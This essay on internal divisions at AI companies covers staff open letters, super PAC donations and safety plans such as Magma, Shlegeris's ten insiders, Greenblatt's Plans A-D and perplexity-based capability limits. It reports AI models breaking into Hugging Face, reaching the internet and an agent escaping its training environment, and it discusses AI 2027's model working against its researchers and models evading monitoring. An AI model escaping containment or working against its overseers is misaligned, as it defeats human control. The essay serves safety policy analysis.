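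The 1.9% figure for Google DeepMind is less reliable because the 199 signers come from all of Google, including at least one security officer in its cloud business, while the headcount covers only the AI unit. If the headcount is right, the unit's own rate must be lower. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is more reliable, since OpenAI would match Anthropic's rate only if it had about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of the LinkedIn figure.

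Employees who signed the statement were mostly agreeing with their bosses rather than rebelling against them. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and OpenAI's chief research officer. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. The signatories were asking the government to act, so no company had to change a decision or give anything up.

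Meta is the exception, because its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued the other way. Zhao wrote that society might not be ready for the speed of progress. A disagreement between two people that senior is good evidence that Meta doesn't have a single view. Zuckerberg was still likely to prevail, since he holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes.

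The signers of the shared text also held some very different views. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at the same company, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both could sign because the statement is about preparation. If somebody proposed an actual slowdown, they might well disagree about it.

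Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, objected to this vagueness. He called the statement "softpedaling" and said phrases like "emerging risks" let readers imagine today's security problems while signers have human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was the right choice, because a blunter statement would have attracted fewer people and companies. Both seem right, since the vagueness helped the statement show that the subject is respectable but made it harder to tell what AI researchers believe.

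Some of the signers later took greater risks. The July list includes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, and Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed.

### Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future

OpenAI staff had a more direct conflict with one of their leaders over Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future started in August 2025 with plans to work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The group says it supports federal AI rules and opposes policies that would stifle innovation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million, and the group said they would give another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026.

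Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against one of its main targets, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Groups on the other side spent more than $19 million, and Bores narrowly lost the primary in June (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*).

Brockman said he had donated in a personal capacity, but some employees saw the gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify how the company was connected to the super PAC, an employee told Transformer (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On June 1 the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a blog post, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*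 (Lovely, 2026), which draws on the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI published the post that day as *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), and stated in it that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

The employees got the statement they had asked for, and several welcomed it. One researcher was pleased to have something to show congressional staff. But the statement didn't mention that Lehane had advised on setting up the group. In May, the head of an affiliated organization had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his funders, and he later said the corporate funders "all have a say". Both OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had given any money.

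People in Washington had been treating OpenAI as a single actor all along. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy there, wrote that congressional offices routinely said "OpenAI wants" and then described what Leading the Future wanted, because OpenAI's executives funded the group. Obsolete, a newsletter by Lovely, argues that this suited the company, which could disown the group to its employees while still benefiting from its work. OpenAI's lobbyists and the group its president helped fund may have had different aims, but congressional aides couldn't easily tell them apart.

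Around June 11, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he and his wife had no plans to donate more "at this time". He made no public announcement, and The New York Times first reported the news at the end of September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

Meanwhile, seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports tighter safety rules. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of it. The gifts did little to close the funding gap, since Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, compared with nearly $76 million for Leading the Future. But they showed that some employees were willing to oppose their president under their own names. California law makes this easier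 by forbidding employers from controlling their staff's political activity.

Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that the donations of Anthropic's employees, unlike those of OpenAI's employees, matched the politics of their chief executive. On politics at least, Anthropic looks much more like a single actor than OpenAI does.

People disagree about why Brockman stopped giving. Lovely credits the employees, and Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from both inside and outside the company. Brockman's message mentions the distraction to staff, which supports the view that pressure from employees mattered. But the second payment was due by the end of March, so it was already late when the meeting with Lehane took place. In May, Brockman also said in an interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, and journalists were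 reporting that an affiliate had paid influencers to warn about Chinese AI. The staff's anger probably contributed to his decision to cancel the late payment, but Brockman declined to comment, so it is hard to say more.

Brockman's decision was also easy to reverse. He was spending his own money, so he needed nobody's agreement to stop, and the super PAC could manage without him because Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a large venture capital firm, had given it $25 million each. Company decisions usually involve more people, but OpenAI changed one around the same time. Transformer reported that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, then dropped it and endorsed a much stronger bill in the weeks after employees expressed disappointment. The timing is consistent with staff having influenced the change, but OpenAI may have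 had other reasons.

### Why nearly everyone signed in 2023 and few did later

None of these campaigns drew nearly as large a share of staff as the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, which 96% of OpenAI's staff signed. Limiting the comparison to OpenAI employees controls for differences between companies.

| Campaign | OpenAI staff who joined | Share of staff | What joining cost | Who had to act |
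|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 letter | 738 | 96% | Little, once Microsoft had offered everyone a job | Four directors |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" | 93 by February 28 | Around 1% | Some risk, which signers could reduce by staying anonymous | Leaders of OpenAI and Google |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | About 350 | 3.3% | Almost nothing, since senior leaders had signed | The US government |
| Gifts to Guardrails Alliance | 7 | Under 0.1% | $5,000 or more for each named donor | Voters |

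Money explains part of the gap. Employees who signed in 2023 were protecting their own savings, because Altman's removal had put their share sale "in jeopardy" (Fortune, 2023). Nobody stood to gain financially from either of the 2026 open letters. An actual slowdown might have reduced the value of the signers' shares, but asking for tools to make one possible was unlikely to do so.

Fear of punishment only partly explains why staff don't sign open letters. About half of the people who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" hid their names, compared with 24% for "Pacing the Frontier", which suggests that staff feel safer when their leaders agree with them. But about 90% of Anthropic's staff didn't sign "Pacing the Frontier" even though their chief executive had, and few of them are likely to have thought that signing would get them fired.

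The threshold formula from the 2023 case shows how this can happen, because it depends only on the ratio between the gain from signing and the loss from signing alone. The employee who stood to gain $100,000 or lose $1 million waited for 90% of the staff to sign. An employee who stands to gain $100 or lose $1,000 would also wait for 90%. Signing "Pacing the Frontier" had almost no downside, but adding one more name to a list of a thousand also achieved very little, so even the bother of reading the statement and checking with a manager could put people off.

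Signing rates also depended on what the signers were asking for. In 2023 they wanted four identifiable people to reverse one decision within days, and everyone at the company knew about the demand. "Pacing the Frontier" concerned an international effort that might take years. Trask calculated his rates about a day after the statement became public, when some employees probably hadn't read it yet. Others may have disagreed with it or, like Soares, wanted something stronger. OpenAI had also grown from about 770 people to perhaps 10,000, many of them in sales and other jobs far from the research. A low signing rate therefore doesn't show how many employees are worried about AI.

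In the 2023 letter, staff also threatened to leave, and Fortune (2023) thought the danger of losing so many people ended the crisis. Neither of the big letters of 2026 included such a threat. Obsolete argues that scarcity still gives AI researchers a great deal of leverage, and that OpenAI was fairly open about the Hugging Face attack because hiding it would have turned its employees against it. That example is weak, since Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. The point about scarcity is stronger, and it means that who signs a letter can matter more than how many people sign. OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer both signed "Pacing the Frontier". If those two had threatened to resign unless the company delayed a model, Altman would have had far more reason to listen than he had when 93 employees asked him to refuse the Pentagon.

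## Safety plans designed for a divided company

A chief scientist who threatens to resign may win an argument about one model. Carrying out a safety plan requires winning several such arguments over a year or more, and different people have to agree each time.

### The Magma plan, one step at a time

Karnofsky's and Clymer's plans for Magma, their imaginary AI company, differ in timing but include the same five steps. Magma notices that its AI is dangerous, spends money and computing power on safety, delays releases when it has to, shares what it learns, and uses its AI to protect the world from less careful developers. In a real company, each step needs the consent of different people.

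| Step | Whose consent it needs | What happens if they disagree | Division most likely to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | Testers, and the managers who give them access and chips | Training continues | Information |
| Spend on safety | The chief executive and research leaders | Chips stay with the teams that have them | Aims |
| Delay a release | The chief executive, plus directors, staff and investors if the delay is long | An unreleased model usually waits for the chief executive's decision, and a released one stays on sale | Aims, then execution |
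| Share information | Research leaders, lawyers and security staff | The information stays secret | Aims |
| Use the AI for defence | Product and security teams, and the customers who install the fixes | The company sells the model as an ordinary product | Execution |

Noticing the danger requires the least agreement because one tester can do it alone. But the finding matters only if it reaches someone who can act on it. At OpenAI in 2026, one team discovered that models were reaching the internet, but other staff still restarted the tests weeks later. This could happen without anyone wanting a bad outcome. People's aims can also interfere, because test results are rarely clear-cut and a manager with a launch date will probably ask for more proof than one without.

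Safety staff have to win the argument for safety spending again every few months, whenever the company buys chips or changes its priorities. Their opponents may have no objection to safety but need the same chips for something urgent.

A long delay has the same weakness, because colleagues who dislike it can keep reopening the question. Suppose they try every month, with a 5% chance of success each time. A six-month delay then has a 74% chance of surviving (0.95⁶), while a 24-month delay has a 29% chance (0.95²⁴). Karnofsky gave Magma between 6 and 24 months before a less careful rival could catch up, but in a divided company, the coalition behind the delay might break up well before then.

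Sharing information is unusual because one determined employee can do it without anyone's consent, and the company can't take it back. Sharing it with permission is harder. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published some of the company's internal measurements in November 2026. He wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this "took some consideration" because it showed competitors where OpenAI stood. He was senior enough to argue for publishing them. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whose work at OpenAI also involved sharing information with outsiders, lost their jobs in a dispute over what they were allowed to say.

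The defensive step causes the least conflict over aims, since safety staff want to protect the world from hackers and sales staff want to sell that protection. They are more likely to disagree about timing. Karnofsky wanted Magma to wait for a system that was trustworthy as well as powerful, but a sales team has a reason to start as soon as the system is powerful. If the company's leaders don't decide who gets access and when, the sales team may do so through the contracts it signs.

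### Ten worried people in an indifferent company

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks too much planning assumes a responsible company with a comfortable lead. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he sorted AI developers by how rushed and how reasonable they are. His main concern was misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

The most careful developer in Shlegeris's list wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if a model tries hard to get around the safeguards. He doubts that competition will let anyone meet this standard. A rushed but reasonable developer cares about the danger but has too little time to do much careful work on it. A rushed and unreasonable one is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. Shlegeris also considers a developer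 in a war for survival, which would take enormous risks because it would be as unhappy to lose to its enemy as to its own AI.

Shlegeris developed the rushed and unreasonable case in detail, partly in conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. In this scenario, the company occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, though ten of its employees do. These ten have very little political capital, but they have some freedom because the company is a "do-ocracy", where people can mostly work on what they choose. They can continue only as long as leaving them alone is less trouble than firing them.

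Their safety measures therefore have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team having 3% of the company's computing power. The measures also have to require very little work from anyone else, because colleagues will get rid of anything that makes their own work harder. The team can use complicated methods if nobody else has to deal with the complications.

Even a small demand on other people's time adds up. Suppose the ten propose a form that takes each of the company's 1,000 engineers five minutes a day. Filling it out would take 83 hours a day across the company, about the daily work of ten full-time employees. A program that reads the engineers' records overnight might catch fewer problems, but nobody would have a reason to complain.

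In Tsebelis's terms, Shlegeris looks for measures without veto players. The ten only need the head of product not to care enough to object, whether or not that person agrees that misalignment is dangerous. That is much easier to get than support for a six-month delay, but it limits what the ten can achieve. They can monitor a model that the company has decided to release but can't stop the release.

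Shlegeris expects many more worried people to work outside an irresponsible company than inside it, and he wants those outside to help. If one irresponsible company is clearly ahead, he suggests that its more responsible rivals concentrate on safety research that the leader could adopt, even if that perhaps means doing less to make their own models safer. If several companies are equally advanced and only some are careless, the ten worried employees at a careless company should concentrate on stopping it from causing a disaster, while researchers at the more careful companies can produce the work that benefits everyone.

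Readers of the essay thought Shlegeris had overestimated how much the ten could get done. One, who had worked at Google, pointed out that ten people among 1,000 researchers would start with about 1% of the computing power, and guessed they would end up with 0.3%, because a company that undervalues their work won't give them an equal share. Another thought 3% of the computing power was probably more than OpenAI once promised its Superalignment team, because that team's 20% came from a much smaller stock of chips.

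The reader who guessed 0.3% thought even that was enough for useful work, so the tenfold gap between these estimates matters less than it seems. That reader's main objection was that almost anything useful affects other people's work, since even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. The reader made a partial exception for checking records of how staff use the company's models, especially if the same checks produced something the company wanted for other reasons.

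Other readers worried that the ten might not know what was going on. Information spreads poorly in any fast-moving organization of more than 1,000 people, even if nobody is hiding it. If AI does most of the research, a few trusted people might run the most important project in secret, and the ten would keep their jobs without knowing what the company was building. Managers might also decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them.

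These objections seem right in ordinary times, when a team with no allies can't change how a thousand people work, but they are weaker after an accident. OpenAI adopted expensive monitoring and a rule for pausing suspicious runs only after its models broke into Hugging Face. In a crisis, organizations tend to use whatever procedures they already have, as Allison found in studying the Cuban missile crisis. If ten people have spent a year testing a shutdown procedure, the company might adopt it within a week of an accident.

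Outside help may be harder to arrange than Shlegeris assumed, because OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 gave insiders a reason to avoid frank calls with outside evaluators. Outsiders can still publish methods that the ten insiders could use without discussing company secrets. One reader also suggested measures that improve the product, such as catching attempts to misuse it. Colleagues might defend those measures even after the ten had left, but the measures wouldn't necessarily address the dangers that worried the ten most.

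### Plans that depend on political will

Shlegeris described one unpromising situation, and *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) covers a range of them. Its plans differ in how much political will they need, and therefore in how much time they leave for safety work.

| Plan | Who has to take the danger seriously | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
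| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Whatever the team can do as the company presses on |

Magma roughly fits Plan C, although Karnofsky gave it more time than Greenblatt gives the leading company in his plan. Plan D is close to Shlegeris's scenario of ten people. Plan E assumes even less will than Plan D.

Plan C still treats the company as one agent that uses its lead for safety, so it has all the weaknesses of the Magma plan. But Greenblatt pairs it with Plan D, which gives planners a fallback if the company's leaders change their minds, so he doesn't need to predict who will win the argument inside the company.

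Whether to prepare for Plan C or Plan D depends partly on how much the work for one would help under the other. In an example with invented numbers, an ambitious safety method would cut the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points under Plan C but would be useless under Plan D, because it needs the whole company to cooperate. A second method that takes little effort would cut the risk by 4 points under either plan. If the chance of Plan C is 25% and the chance of Plan D is 50%, the ambitious method would cut the risk by 2.5 points on average and the second method by 3. With Plan D still at 50%, the ambitious method becomes the better choice only when the chance of Plan C exceeds one in three.

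A real company can move between these plans. In May 2026, OpenAI didn't slow down in response to what one of its teams had noticed, much as one would expect under Plan D. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was holding back its largest training run, which looked more like a brief Plan C. It paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an AI agent escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was training it. Political will inside a company can rise quickly after a scare and may fall just as quickly, so the people who care about safety need to know in advance what they would ask for.

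The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, shows how a small change in people's willingness to act could matter. Safety researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, find worrying but inconclusive signs that its newest model is working against them, and somebody leaks their findings to the press. The White House considers replacing the chief executive, but after employees protest, it settles for an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials.

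In *AI 2027*, the researchers ask the committee to stop using the model. Others reply that the evidence is weak and that a Chinese rival is only months behind. The scenario has two endings, one for each way the vote could go. If the committee keeps using the model, AI eventually kills almost everyone. If it slows down, outside experts join the company, its researchers build models they can understand, and humanity survives, though a small group of people ends up with a great deal of power.

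The evidence, the model and the rival are the same in both endings of *AI 2027*, and only the committee's vote differs. Allison's governmental-politics model explains events in the same way, and this makes *AI 2027* a better guide to a divided company than a plan for Magma, a hypothetical company treated as one decision-maker. But *AI 2027* doesn't explain why enough members would change sides, so a reader who wants the better ending can't tell whether to work on stronger evidence or on getting another safety researcher onto the committee.

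The scenario is more realistic about what happens after the vote. Even in the ending where the committee chooses to slow down, many people at the company still want to race, and the company doesn't shut the model down immediately. A real committee would probably also have to decide what "slowing down" permits, and whoever runs the model from day to day would have a lot of influence over that decision.

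### Promises between companies

Many objections to a delay would no longer be persuasive if rivals delayed too. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

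They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as someone choosing among eight equally likely options.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman's statement didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one didn't. These are the points people in a divided company are likely to fight over. People who disagree about safeguards can still sign a statement that leaves those points open. Twelve days before the statement, Altman had told The New York Times that he and Brockman differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes'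 *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) described a scheme in which each company adopts the common limits for itself and promises not to cross one until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's scores. But he objected to relying on the prediction score (also called pretraining loss) because it reflects only the stage of training in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and not the next one, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

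*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) summarizes his figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar scores. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

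Kaplan also warned that a company could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. In a company that acts as one decision-maker, this would be deliberate cheating. In a divided company, a team with a deadline might change how it trains the model for a reason that sounds legitimate, and the directors might never learn that the change also kept the model under the limit.

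His last objection was that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Holmström and Milgrom's warning about rewarding only measurable work applies here too. The limit would also move chips and researchers to the reinforcement learning teams, giving those teams' leaders more influence over the company's next decision.

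Kaplan wants companies to also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they leave more to argue about because somebody has to choose and interpret the tests. A worried employee can more easily point to a single number when a manager wants to go ahead. Kaplan's package seems to describe the danger better, but it would need an outside judge more than Pachocki's number does.

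Even a perfect measure wouldn't ensure that the companies kept their word. The political scientist Robert Putnam described the same difficulty in diplomacy in 1988. A negotiator has to reach a deal with foreigners and then get people at home to accept it. Some governments break agreements by choice, but Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where leaders can't deliver what they promised.

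Suppose three AI companies agree on a limit. Each chief executive has a 90% chance of still wanting to respect it later, and an 80% chance of getting the company to go along. If these chances are independent, each company respects the limit with probability 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and all three do so with probability 0.72³, or 37%. A planner who thought of each company as one person would leave out the 80% and arrive at 0.9³, or 73%. The real chances aren't independent, because one company's breach gives people at the others a reason to demand that their own company break the limit too.

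An agreement can also strengthen the people who want to keep it. At present, a safety researcher who asks for a delay has to answer the objection that rivals will race ahead. If the rivals have publicly accepted the same limit, the objection is weaker, and colleagues who want to break the agreement have to explain why their company should be the first to do so. This may be the main benefit of a voluntary agreement, though it depends on people being able to see whether rivals comply.

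OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have already made related promises. On September 29, 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord provides for internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny, and the government was considering whether to make it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

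That description is fair, but audits and board scrutiny could still help when information doesn't reach the right people or decisions aren't carried out, which a promise between chief executives doesn't address. An outside auditor might discover that a warning never reached the directors. But the company's leaders can ignore the auditor if the audit has no legal force.

### How a company can bind its future leaders

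A promise also has to hold after the people who made it leave. Planning for turnover may not be enough, since Anthropic's unconditional promise to stop training lasted less than three years even though most of the same people were still in charge.

The philosopher Jon Elster initially compared promises that limit one's own later choices to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he conceded that constitutions often work differently, because the people who write them are usually trying to bind other people. In a divided company, too, safety staff who persuade the board to adopt a strict rule are mainly binding the product managers and chief executives who will want to break it later.

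A rule is weak if the people it restrains can repeal it alone. A company can strengthen the rule by giving a say over amendments to someone who gains nothing from loosening it. OpenAI has done part of this by agreeing to notify California's attorney general before its foundation consents to a change of control. The foundation's directors therefore have to consider possible opposition from an official who doesn't own shares, work for the company or depend on its approval.

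Division can make a company's promises easier to trust. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that English kings had struggled to borrow because they could refuse to repay. After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's cooperation to change the terms, and lenders trusted the government more. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697. War also increased the need for money, but an untrustworthy government would have found it harder to borrow that much. By the same reasoning, rivals might trust an AI company more if its chief executive needed an independent body's agreement to abandon a shared limit.

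A company can also change what happens when nobody acts. For example, it could allow a major training run to continue only if an independent safety committee renewed its permission every 90 days. A deadlock would then stop the run, whereas at present it usually lets the run continue. Approval from one well-informed committee would be easier for managers to accept than six separate approvals, which would stop runs so often that managers would soon find ways around the rule.

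A simpler safeguard would be to delay any change that loosens a framework until six months after the vote. Anthropic narrowed one of its security commitments eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. With the delay, no company could loosen a rule for a model that was about to launch. Leaders could still correct mistakes, but they would have to do so before they knew which product would benefit.

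Binding future leaders has a drawback, because they may know more than the people who bound them. If a careless rival is about to release something dangerous, a rule that stops a careful company from acting could make matters worse. The case for strict rules is therefore strongest where leaders are most likely to deceive themselves, for example when their product is late and they must judge whether it is safe. It is weaker for decisions about the rest of the world, such as whether to help a government defend itself.

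### When one decision-maker is a good enough model

The Magma plans are still useful. Karnofsky and Clymer were mainly asking what a willing company should do, and that question needs an answer even if no company is willing. Shlegeris's ten people also need an answer, so that they know how to use a three-month delay if the chief executive suddenly offers them one.

Treating the company as a single actor also keeps planning manageable. If each of the seven groups in a frontier company can support a proposal, oppose it or stay out of the way, there are 3⁷, or 2,187, possible combinations of positions, too many to write a plan for each. It is much easier to work out the best course for one careful agent and then ask which groups would block it than to start with the groups.

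Treating a company as one decision-maker can be nearly accurate when its chief executive is dominant. Meta's chief scientist can disagree with Mark Zuckerberg but can't outvote him, so a planner could reasonably treat Meta as one agent when predicting whether it will join a slowdown. But that agent would have Zuckerberg's aims, whereas Clymer's Magma cares only about reducing extreme risks.

Treating a company as one agent is usually adequate for deciding what it ought to do, but it is adequate for predicting what the company will do only under certain conditions. One person, or a group that agrees on the matter at hand, must be able to decide. The evidence must reach them in time, and the people who carry out the decision must be unable or unwilling to undo it. The decision-makers must also keep their jobs and their views for as long as the plan lasts.

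A short pause after an obvious accident can meet all of these conditions, as OpenAI's two-week training pause in the summer of 2026 more or less did. Permanently giving up a place at the frontier almost certainly can't meet them, because it would take years and nearly everyone in the company would lose something. A planner can test the cases in between by imagining a different head of product, a new chief scientist or a less patient investor. If any of these changes would reverse the decision, the planner needs to know more about the people involved.

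The condition about evidence is easy to overlook when a company has a strong leader. A chief executive who can replace anyone can easily impose a single set of aims, but employees who fear for their jobs may not report bad news. The company would then act on the wishes of one person who knew less than the testers did.
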